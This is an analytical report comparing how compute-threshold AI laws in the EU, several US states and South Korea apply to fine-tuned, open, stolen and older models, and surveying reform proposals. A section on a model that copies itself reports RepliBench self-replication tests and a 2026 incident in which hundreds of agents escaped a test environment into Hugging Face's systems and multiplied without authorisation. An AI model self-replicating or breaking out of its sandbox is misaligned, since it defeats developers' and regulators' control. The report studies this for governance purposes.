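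Illinois differs mainly in requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check whether a developer had wrongly treated a major update as a minor one, which would help with the weakness in New York's test for substantial modification. The audit would not cover a stranger's copy of the model, because the stranger is not a frontier developer.

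### South Korea's broader wording

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, applies its main safety duties to AI systems above a compute threshold, which its enforcement decree sets at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. Under the decree, the duties apply only if the system also uses the most advanced technology and its risks could seriously and widely affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. A system above the threshold may therefore be exempt if its technology is no longer the most advanced.

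Article 32 of the act requires an "AI business operator" to identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its lifecycle. The operator must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents and submit the results to the science ministry. The act doesn't specifically require the operator to report stolen weights.

South Korea's act differs from the American laws mainly in its definition of an operator, which includes companies that develop and supply AI and companies that use another developer's AI to offer products or services. Article 32 doesn't explicitly require the operator to have done the training itself. If a hosting company in Seoul served an unmodified copy of the example model, the system's cumulative compute would still be 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the company could fall within the article's wording.

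The same applies to the second firm. Its fine-tune brings the total to 2.001 × 10^26 FLOP, and the act has no separate condition on how much of that compute the firm itself used. Article 32 doesn't assign most of the risk assessment to the original developer and incident monitoring to the hosting company, though the ministry could reasonably expect them to divide the duties this way.

No clause specifically addresses distillation. The word "cumulative" clearly applies to several rounds of training on the same weights, but applying it to a teacher model's training would strain its meaning.

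South Korea also requires a foreign company with no office there to appoint a local representative if it passes one of several size thresholds, such as an average of a million daily users in the country. This duty doesn't depend on training compute, so it could apply to a popular service running someone else's small model.

An operator that neglects its safety duties first receives an order to correct the problem, and faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) if it ignores the order. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

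### The five laws compared

In the table, "host" means a company that serves an unmodified copy and has trained no large models itself.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York (amended) | SB 315, Illinois | AI Basic Act, South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP, plus conditions on technology and risk |
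| Later fine-tuning | Separate test: 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million | Counts toward the model's total | Counts toward the model's total | Probably as in California | Probably counts toward the total |
| Distillation | No clause | No clause | Clause removed in 2026 | Probably no clause | No clause |
| Who has the duties | Whoever does the original training or a very large fine-tune | Whoever trains a frontier model with enough compute of their own | As in California | As in California | Developers, and companies offering services that use AI |
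| Substantially modified model | Covered by the developer's yearly review | New report when deployed | New report when deployed | New report when deployed | Risk work continues through the lifecycle |
| Theft of weights | Report if it raises the risk of critical harm | Report if someone is killed or injured | Report if someone is killed or injured | Probably as in New York | No specific duty to report |
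| Host | None, but its cloud provider might have duties | None | None | None | Unclear |
| In force | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, partly 2028 | 22 January 2026 |

### Effective dates and federal pre-emption

Only California's and South Korea's laws are due to be in force in December 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois's disclosure and whistleblower rules start then, but large developers have until January 2028 to comply with the rules on frameworks and audits.

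A federal law could override all three state laws, but Congress had not passed one that did so by early October 2026. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so blocking these laws would still take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

Two federal proposals from the summer of 2026 would keep much of the states' approach. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with the draft Great American AI Act. The draft has similar requirements for frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, but it adds a revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers and penalties of up to $1 million a day. A small company that trained the example model of 2×10^26 operations might therefore have duties in California but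 none under the federal draft.

Under the second proposal, described in the Office of Representative Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), licensed independent organisations would assess how "very large" frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The proposal's definition of that risk includes harm from developing, storing or using a model, but only when the risk comes from a frontier developer's actions.

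## 2025 to 2026: Open, stolen and older models under the rules in force

A developer can lose control of a model's weights by publishing them or by having them stolen. In both cases the EU's rules place obligations on the developer and do little about whoever holds a copy. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order them off the market and fine their providers. It can use these powers only against providers, and cannot use them to recover weights that others have already downloaded. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

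### Open-weight models above 10^25 FLOP

According to the European Commission, the provider of a model with systemic risk must comply with all the obligations on model providers, whether or not the model is open-source. Uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the EU market if the upload is part of a commercial activity. The rules therefore also cover a developer in China or the United States that uploads such a model this way. The developer must also appoint a representative in the EU before the upload, which the provider of a smaller open-source model may not have to do.

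Few open-weight models are clearly above the threshold. Meta reports using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train its 405B model. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, with 340 billion parameters and 9 trillion training tokens, comes to about 1.8 × 10^25 by the training formula. Both models date from 2024 and fall under the transition period, so the providers of the clearest examples of open models with systemic risk don't yet have to comply.

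Newer open models are more capable but still behind the best closed ones. On average, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got about halfway through the simulated network attack described earlier, while the leading American models got most of the way.

A regulator can't determine from these results whether K3 is above 10^25 FLOP, because DeepSeek-R1 matched one of the strongest models of its time with less than half that amount. If an open model is below the threshold and doesn't otherwise match the most advanced models, its provider has no systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates the model. Designation after release has limited value, because the provider can no longer change the copies people already have.

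### What the Commission can do about a downloaded copy

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its ordinary duties, to reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Although these are requests, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make any promises the provider offers there legally binding.

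The Act defines recall for AI systems but not for models. Recalling a system means taking any measure "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use. Withdrawal means a measure aiming to stop a system in the supply chain from becoming available. If the same meanings apply to models, a measure can count as a recall even if it fails.

A model that runs only on its developer's servers would be easy to recall, because the developer can switch it off. The table compares that case with the 405B example, assuming the powers already applied to both.

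| Power | Model available only through the developer's API | Weights that people have downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | The developer can describe use and incidents | The developer can describe its own tests, but probably not who has copies or what they do |
| Evaluate the model | The Commission tests the version in use | One test covers every exact copy, but not altered ones |
| Require mitigation | The developer updates the model or its filters for everyone | Only new downloads change |
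| Restrict or withdraw | EU customers lose access | The developer deletes its own upload, but other people's uploads stay online |
| Recall | The developer switches the model off | The developer can ask holders to delete their copies |
| Fine | The developer pays | The developer pays, and the copies keep working |

A hosting company that serves the 405B model unchanged isn't its provider, so the Commission couldn't use Article 93 to make the company stop. National authorities, which enforce the separate rules on most AI systems, might be able to act against a chatbot built on the model, but only if the chatbot itself broke those rules.

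Evaluation is probably the most useful power once copies are in circulation. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for access to the weights, the source code and the machines that host the model. It can demand all the access the provider's own employees have, or more if the evaluation requires it. It can also make the provider turn off logging that would record what the testers do. For an open-weight model, the Commission could download the weights itself, though it might still need the provider's records. A finding that the model helps people make weapons would hold for every exact copy, and the Commission could warn hosting companies even though it couldn't give them orders.

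The same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and the Commission must find that the provider appears to have broken the Act. This emergency power would be most useful before release, because nobody can take back a model's weights afterwards. The compute threshold helps because providers must notify the Commission once they know a model will cross 10^25 FLOP, which can be before training begins. The Commission may therefore have months to examine the model before release.

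Fines can punish a provider for what it did before release, such as publishing weights without testing them properly, but they make less sense for a failed recall. The Commission can fine only intentional or negligent conduct, so a provider that asked every known host to delete the weights would have a good defence if some refused.

A provider could improve its chances by adding a recall clause to the licence that requires users to stop running the model if the Commission orders its withdrawal. With a smaller model, the provider might lose its open-source exemption unless the Commission accepted the clause as a reasonable safety term. A model with systemic risk doesn't get that exemption, so its provider would lose nothing by adding the clause. Law-abiding hosts would probably comply, but criminals would not.

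The Commission can fine a provider up to five years after the conduct, and if the conduct continues, the five years begin only when it stops. A provider that never assesses the risks of its open model could therefore be fined for as long as the duty lasts. Each request for information or access restarts the five years, up to a normal maximum of ten.

### Stolen weights

The weights of the closed 2×10^26 example, in its one-trillion-parameter version, take up about two terabytes. A thief could copy them over a connection of one gigabit per second in around four and a half hours, and could finish before the overnight staff noticed.

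An EU provider has to protect the model and its physical infrastructure from theft, where appropriate throughout the model's lifecycle. A developer that publishes the weights must protect them until release, after which guarding them has little point. If the model is stolen, the provider has to report the theft to the AI Office without undue delay, even if nobody has been hurt, whereas the American state laws require a report only after a death or injury.

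The thief is much harder to bring under these laws:

- In the EU, the thief didn't develop the model and so isn't its provider.
- In California, and under the New York and Illinois laws that take effect in 2027, the thief isn't a frontier developer, because stealing a model takes no training compute.
- In South Korea, the wording could cover a thief who offers a service based on the model, but someone like that is unlikely to file a risk assessment.

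A compute threshold would apply to the thief only after a great deal of further training. The thief would have to use more than a third of the original compute, or about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, to meet the Commission's criterion, and more than 10^26 FLOP of their own to meet the threshold in the state laws.

The stolen model might not have any provider in the EU if its developer was still testing it and had never offered it to anyone when the thief began selling access to Europeans. This is because the developer didn't place the model on the market and the thief didn't develop it. The Commission's rule for models whose developers have excluded the EU doesn't clearly help, because it assumes that the developer supplied the model to another company. The Commission could still hold the developer responsible if the developer had already used the model in internal processes essential to a service for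 others, since the Commission treats such use as placing the model on the market.

The company that rents out the chips has no duties under these thresholds either, and none of the American rules on large computing clusters described earlier is in force. This gap matters more than the one for thieves, because a cloud company with a business to protect would probably obey a reporting rule. A thief has already broken the criminal law and would probably ignore one.

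### A model that runs its own copy

An AI system might also copy its own weights to another computer and run there without permission. The Act defines a provider as a person, a company, a public authority or another "body", so a model can't owe duties for its own copy. The developer remains responsible and must report the escape to the AI Office as a serious incident. The owner of the computer running the copy has no duty under any compute threshold and may not know the copy is there.

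How realistic this is depends on several abilities. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the skills a model would need to replicate itself. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of 20 groups of tasks when given ten attempts at each task, and in nine groups on the hardest versions. The models could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running for long. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

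That conclusion is now old, and the models of late 2026 are much more capable, so the scores are better read as a minimum. Hardware remains an obstacle. A copy of the 405B model would need more memory than ten 80-gigabyte chips provide, and someone would have to pay for the chips. Identity checks at cloud companies might therefore stop an escaped model at the step where the 2025 models struggled. Order 14110 called for such checks on some foreign customers, but that provision lapsed with the rest of the order.

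The best-known loss of control so far occurred in July 2026, when agents running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) puts the number of agents at more than 700. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, the agents multiplied without authorisation and exchanged tens of thousands of messages.

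Running more agents differs from having the weights on someone else's machine, because a developer can shut down agents on computers it still controls but can't shut down a stolen copy. The incident still shows that running a model can cause serious harm when no training run is crossing any threshold.

### Models released before August 2025

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but providers have two more years to comply for models already on the market by then. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that the AI Office's full enforcement powers over these older models also start in August 2027. Until then, the Commission can do little to make Meta assess the 405B model.

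Some of the duties are hard to meet for a model that already exists. A provider may no longer know where part of its training data came from, or may have collected data in a way it can't now undo. In section 5.3 of its guidelines, the European Commission says providers of older models don't have to retrain them, or make them "unlearn" particular data, in three situations:

- it is impossible to do this for actions performed in the past;
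- some of the information about the training data isn't available;
- retrieving the information would burden the provider disproportionately.

The provider must disclose and justify each such gap in its copyright policy and in its public summary of the training content. Disclosing the missing records is a reasonable substitute for repeating the pre-training, which for the 405B example would cost about $27 million at the prices Heim and Koessler used and would not replace any of the copies already downloaded.

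The concession seems to cover only the duties about data, since the provider has to explain itself in the documents on data. It doesn't mention risk assessment. Meta can still test the 405B model in 2027, because the weights haven't changed since 2024, and the tests will be better by then. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta had not signed the code of practice by the end of July 2026. Companies that don't follow the code have to show compliance some other way, and the Commission warns that it may send them more requests for information and access.

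The transition period may also cover new versions of older models. The Commission applies it to older models "throughout their entire lifecycle" and treats all further training by the same provider as part of the same model. Suppose a developer released a model in June 2025 and then used reasoning training to make it far better at hacking in 2026. On this reading, the new version is still the 2025 model, and the developer has until August 2027 to comply. That would be strange, since the new version may be among the most capable models on the market.

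A company that modifies someone else's old model is probably in a worse position. If it trained the 405B example on 5.5 trillion more tokens and released the result in the EU in 2026, it would pass the one-third threshold and become the provider of a new model. It would have to evaluate that model immediately, without the documentation that Meta doesn't have to complete until 2027.

### The first months of enforcement

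The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is more plausible because 29 August was a Saturday.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead says the replies from more than 30 companies were about safety and security. It adds that Chinese companies also received requests, which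 matters because several of the strongest open-weight models come from China. The Commission has not named the recipients.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, but the Act allows fines for model providers that fail to answer a request or that give false or incomplete answers. The provider of an open-weight model can answer the question about monitoring only in part, because it can monitor its own API but can't see what people do with copies on their own computers.

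On 6 November the Commission sent further questions about the summer's incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had also escaped from tests. DN reports that it wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which happened in Europe, which models caused them, and what the companies had changed since. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Portuguese journalists that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. If developers can lose track of agents in their own tests, they will miss some of the incidents they have a duty to track involving copies of their models run by other people.

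It is disputed whether the Act covers incidents during tests. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and some lawyers conclude that the duties don't apply to a model still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that, according to a Commission official, the Commission won't apply the rules during testing but will if the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said both had happened with Hugging Face.

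The lawyers' reading of the definition is plainer, but the Commission has the better practical argument, because a model that breaks into other companies' computers is no longer confined to research. The Commission could also avoid the dispute if the model under test were a later version of one already on sale, since it treats the two as the same model. A court may have to decide, and the answer would also matter for weights stolen from a developer before release.

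Press accounts differ on how far the Commission has gone. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, says the AI Office is investigating the two companies. But according to ECO, Virkkunen said in November that the first steps are always requests for information and that investigations are also possible. This suggests the Commission had not yet opened formal proceedings. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published on 24 November, still describes the Commission as questioning the companies. Published accounts up to early December mention no fine, withdrawal or recall under the model rules.

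The Commission is also preparing to rely less on what developers tell it. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models. The Commission has few people for this work. Soares counted 145 staff at the AI Office in July, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

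## 2024 to 2026: Proposals for duties that begin after training

A company that hosts a powerful model or fine-tunes it lightly has few duties under the laws now in force, and those laws can do little about someone who steals a model. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several ways to change this. Some proposals would count more kinds of computation toward the existing thresholds. Others would base duties on what a model can do, how much its developer spends, or who runs it. The proposals differ partly because researchers disagree about what a compute threshold is for.

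### Whether a rough filter is good enough

Heim and Koessler defend the threshold as an initial filter. It should identify for regulators the models that might cause large-scale harm, and make companies invest enough in understanding that risk. Closer examination should then determine which safeguards a model needs. Regulators could require precautions in the meantime, but should drop any that turn out to be unnecessary. They accept that capability tests track danger better than compute does, but prefer compute for the first step because a filter has to use something that developers can measure easily and early.

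Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that compute is too poor a measure of risk even for this. She points to small models that beat much larger ones, which she attributes to better data and training methods. For example, Llama-3 8B (8 billion parameters) easily outperforms Falcon 180B (180 billion). She also objects that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

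Her comparisons overstate the difference in compute because they count only parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model takes as much compute to train as a 180-billion-parameter one if it learns from 22.5 times as many tokens, and developers do train small models on a lot of text. The better-performing models also tend to be newer. So the examples are better evidence that a fixed threshold goes out of date than that compute is unimportant among models of the same year.

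Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant problems but doesn't accurately represent the laws that use thresholds. This criticism is fair for Order 14110, which mainly required companies to report to the government, but less fair for the EU's AI Act, which also requires companies to reduce risks and protect the model once it crosses the threshold.

Both sides have since found support. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and calls for a way to update it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in those models first. On the other side, Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) contrasts compute with measures such as low birth weight, which have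 a direct and well-evidenced link to harm. Cohere is an AI developer that the rules could affect, and Hooker led its research group, so the paper restates the same case for policymakers.

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that a threshold rewards developers for finding ways to use less compute. Heim and Koessler answer that, with the same methods, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model. Developers already have a strong reason to save compute, since it costs millions of dollars. The threshold's extra incentive probably matters most to a developer who expects to finish just above it.

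A more serious problem is that a filter can miss a dangerous model, which nobody is then required to examine. Heim and Koessler's defence deals well with the opposite mistake, where the filter catches a harmless model and the developer wastes some money on tests, but it doesn't help with a strong model below the threshold, such as DeepSeek-R1. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why such misses may become more common. While developers improved models mainly by scaling up pre-training, regulators could track the chips and energy involved and roughly predict the results, but they lose that advantage when improvements come from other sources.

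Hooker would replace the fixed number with a percentile that adjusts to the models released each year, and would combine it with other measures in an index of risk. But a developer starting training in January couldn't tell whether the law would apply, because it can't know what its rivals will release by December. Heim and Koessler also want the threshold updated, but point out that it isn't obvious which way it should move. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since the same capability takes less compute, while cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, since more small developers can afford to cross it.

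### Counting fine-tuning, reuse and inference

Pistillo and Villalobos would keep the thresholds but count more toward them. They recommend that:

- the United States count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute;
- the United States and the EU allow for a saving of up to about ten times when a developer reuses an existing model, for example through distillation;
- both allow for a saving of 20% to 76% when a developer enlarges an existing model;
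- both take inference compute into account, using the rough exchange rates described earlier.

The fine-tuning rule is the clearest of these. Suppose one developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and another company fine-tunes it with 1.5 × 10^25, or 17% of the original. The total of 1.05 × 10^26 puts the new model over the American threshold. Because a large modification triggers the duty, the duty naturally falls on whoever makes the modification. The rule leaves a small gap. Fine-tuning the same model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would also bring the total above 10^26, but it wouldn't count because it is only 13% of the original. This can happen only when the original took at least 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's one-third rule leaves a wider gap.

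The rule would affect very few companies. In 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no fine-tuning that took more than about 14% of the pre-training compute, apart from a small robotics model. Very large modifications now happen, such as Cursor's Composer 2, which was trained with about three times the compute of its base model. But a fine-tune that uses little compute would still not count, even if it made a model much better at one dangerous task.

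Heim and Koessler oppose adding any post-training compute to the total. The scaling laws that justify thresholds relate a model's performance to its pre-training compute, so they see no empirical basis for a rule that uses the sum. This objection has become stronger as reasoning training has improved, because one operation of reasoning training can add far more ability than one of pre-training. Their other argument, that post-training uses too little compute to change the total much, has become weaker for models trained this way.

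The adjustments for reuse and enlargement are harder to turn into law because they are ranges, and a regulator needs a single number. Suppose a developer enlarges an old model and uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train the result. If enlargement saved 20% of the compute, that is equivalent to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP of ordinary training, below the EU threshold. If it saved 76%, it is equivalent to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the threshold. The developer and the regulator could each cite real experiments to support opposite conclusions.

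Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list further questions that anyone counting training compute has to answer. When a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice? Does a failed experiment count if it didn't improve the model? If a covered model designs a more efficient successor that takes little compute to train, should the successor be covered too? They think each question has an answer, but different states could choose different ones, so a model might be covered in one state and not in another.

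The question of continuous learning bears most directly on finished models. A future model might keep updating its weights while it serves customers. Its developer couldn't then separate training compute from inference compute, and a law that counted all of it would eventually cover any popular model of this kind, however weak.

### A lower threshold for reasoning models

Ord suggests one way to keep compute thresholds useful despite heavy inference. The law would cover models pre-trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and also models above a lower figure, such as 10^24, if their developers had trained them to benefit from heavy inference. The lower figure fits his rule of thumb that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP needs about 700 times the usual inference to perform like one trained with 10^26.

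A type of training would trigger this duty, so the duty would begin before anyone runs the model. The lower threshold would cover DeepSeek-R1. It would also cover the 70-billion-parameter example from earlier sections once someone gave it reasoning training.

Who adds the reasoning training could matter a great deal. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model's developer publishes it without reasoning training, and a small firm adds some with 10^22 FLOP, which costs about $7,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices. The model now meets both conditions. Ord doesn't say whether the duties would fall on the original developer, which didn't give the model this ability, or on the small firm, which may be unable to afford them. A legislator could combine his idea with a rule like California's, which counts each company's own compute, but then neither company would have the duties.

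Ord worries that his proposal is more complicated and less clear-cut than a single number. Training that lets a model "benefit" from heavy inference is hard to define, since almost any model benefits a little. The distinction may also be disappearing. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote in 2025 that basically all frontier companies had copied OpenAI's approach to reasoning. If nearly every new model qualifies, the law in effect has one threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $700,000 to reach and would cover many more developers than today's thresholds do.

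### Measuring what a model can do

A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability, regardless of who made it or how little compute they used. The EU already does something like this when the Commission designates a model below the threshold. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition of frontier models that is based on risk-related capabilities and changes over time.

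For models that change after release, a failed safety test is the most logical trigger, because it would cover a brief but dangerous fine-tune and might not cover a long, harmless one. The duty could fall on whoever made or offered the version that failed.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a bad test result triggers regulation, developers have a reason not to run the test. They also argue that researchers don't yet agree on which properties are dangerous or how to measure them, and that some dangers may arise during training, when a model's abilities are hardest to assess.

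Heim and Koessler's two steps partly solve the incentive problem. If compute determines who must test and the results determine what safeguards they need, a large developer can't avoid the law by staying ignorant. But no compute rule obliges a firm that fine-tunes a model cheaply to test anything. Requiring every such firm to test would be expensive. The UK's AI Security Institute reported an average cost of $10 an attempt for its hacking tasks. At that rate, a hypothetical set of 100 tasks with ten attempts at each would cost $10,000, about six times the cost of fine-tuning the 405B example on a billion tokens. Having a public body test the most widely downloaded versions would be more practical, though it would miss versions that people keep private.

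The law would also have to set a token budget for the test, because the institute found that many models were still improving at the largest budgets it tried. It would then have to choose between a relative and an absolute standard. Under a relative standard like the EU's, a model can leave the class when newer models overtake it, even though it is just as dangerous as before. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon in 2026 will still be able to in 2030, when it may be far behind the most advanced models and running on thousands of computers. An absolute standard would keep it in the class until defences improve.

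### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would move the trigger from the model to the company that develops it. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they say legislators could base the threshold on compute spending instead. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop models at the frontier.

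Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking than pharmaceuticals, because attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate a deployed model and its developer has to keep responding. Regulators approve each drug, which doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank as a whole. This is because a bank can make a safe product risky overnight by changing how it operates.

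A company-based rule could cover several risks that a model threshold misses. A developer might run hundreds of small models, each below the threshold, together as one powerful system. It might fail to stop a rival from stealing a valuable training method, or it might combine a capable general model with a weaker one that knows dangerous biology. The regulator could examine these risks without first calculating training compute.

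The duty would last as long as the company kept spending. Suppose a developer spends $1.5 billion in 2026, trains the 2×10^26 example model, and then cuts its research spending to $300 million a year. Under the sample text, it would be covered only through the end of 2027, even if a hundred million people were still using the model. The AI Act's duties would continue because they follow the model's lifecycle. A legislator could prevent the lapse by keeping a company covered while its large models remain in use, but the law would then need to define a large model again.

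The rule's main weakness is that it does very little about copies held by anyone other than the developer. It would exempt a hosting company that develops nothing, a small firm that fine-tunes a model, and anyone who steals one. It would cover a cloud company that spends billions on its own models, and a regulator could then also examine how that company hosts other developers' models. Two companies that serve the same weights to the same number of people could therefore have very different duties because of research unrelated to those weights.

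This proposal also costs small firms the least, which Ball and Ramakrishnan count among its main advantages, along with saving scarce regulatory staff. They are open to combining approaches, such as using a compute threshold to trigger rules that cover all of a company's risky activities. California's law already resembles this, since a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must explain how it manages catastrophic risk generally.

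According to Lawfare, the American executive branch is considering a related idea, a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. Developers could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would control such a body, or that the body would stifle development. Its members would be developers, so it too would leave out companies that only host models.

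### Duties on whoever serves the model

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms that regulators could require when somebody runs a model. Six monitor activity, for example by recording each account's usage. Seven help to verify such records or show which model is running. Seven enforce limits, for example by filtering answers, restricting access or suspending a customer.

Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms already have commercial technology in use at one or more large providers. Ansari cautions that this shows only that the technology exists, and that a regulator would often need more assurance than a commercial product gives. The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second person independently rated seven, agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two.

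How well the 20 mechanisms work depends on who is trying to get around them. Ansari considers 13 adequate against a customer with few resources, six against one with moderate resources and three against one with the resources of a state. Against a state that runs the model itself, none is adequate and only three offer partial protection, because most of the mechanisms rely on the company running the model to apply them honestly, and a state with its own computers doesn't have to.

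Fine-tuning causes a narrower problem. Someone who can change the weights can remove safeguards that depend on the model's own behaviour, such as refusing requests. Safeguards that a hosting company runs separately can survive if the fine-tuner doesn't also control the hosting. This is a good reason to put some duties on hosts, even when they serve an altered model.

Ansari lists tools but does not draft a law, so a legislator would have to choose what triggers the duties. Heim and Koessler's suggestion of combining training compute with the number of users would work here. A law might apply to anyone who serves a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to over a million people, for as long as they serve it. That would cover a large host of the 405B example but exempt a university that runs it for its staff. It would also exempt a small service that sells the model to criminals, so a few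 basic duties, such as reporting a serious attack, might have to apply to hosts of any size.

Privacy is the most serious objection. A report on a training run concerns one company's work, but records of inference can contain the private questions of millions of people. Ansari compares monitoring individual queries to surveillance of communications, and considers it unresolved whether existing privacy laws would allow enough monitoring to be effective. Filtering requires reading the content of requests or responses, but counting tokens or limiting the rate of requests doesn't. Providers already do some monitoring. OpenAI, for example, keeps logs for 30 days by default to detect abuse. A law could require a host to look for abuse itself without giving the government access to everyone's conversations.

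Small firms might also struggle if the law covered AI users as well as companies that serve models to others. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI that materially affected decisions such as hiring. They argue that a small business might have had to write an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. The example is poor because, by their own account, the bill exempted small businesses that used AI, but a medium-sized company could have had the same trouble. A rule that covered only companies that serve models would affect far fewer firms.

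### Whether existing laws are silent on inference

Ansari describes the AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and an emerging British code as "silent" on inference. This is right about the compute triggers, because serving a model doesn't bring the model or its host closer to a threshold.

Under the AI Act, the duties on the provider of a model with systemic risk can begin before training and continue while the model is available and in use. They also cover the risks of running the model with a larger token budget. Ansari writes that regimes with training-compute thresholds impose their obligations when the training run is complete, but that isn't right for these duties.

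Order 14110 had fewer requirements that applied after training, but it did require owners of very large computing clusters to report them, even if they used the clusters only to run models. Ansari's list also leaves out the American state laws and South Korea's act. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which can happen long after training, and South Korea's duties may cover companies that only serve a model.

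These laws deal with inference mostly through the developer and rarely through the company that performs it. This gap matters mainly for published weights, which people unknown to the developer can run.

### International limits on chips and further training

Some researchers propose treaties that would control the hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares how eight proposals would be enforced. Seven call for on-site inspectors, and four call for official approval before training. Some proposals limit post-training or the speed of a computing cluster as well as training runs. An inspector who must approve everything that runs on a chip could also stop someone from using an existing model.

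Control of enough chips to break the agreement would trigger the duty, which would fall first on governments. They would pass it on to whoever owns the chips, and it would last as long as the chips worked. These are the only proposals here that could directly constrain a thief or a hostile fine-tuner, because both need computers even if they never need to train a model from scratch.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They consider the first two technically manageable even at low thresholds. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and their key components, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored building. As a last resort, inspectors could cut the building's power.

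Finding hidden chips gets much harder as the threshold falls. Satellites can reliably spot facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Running at 40% of peak speed, a facility of that size could train a model to the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about a month, or do a 10^23 FLOP fine-tune in seven hours. Human sources and sales records help, but Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them.

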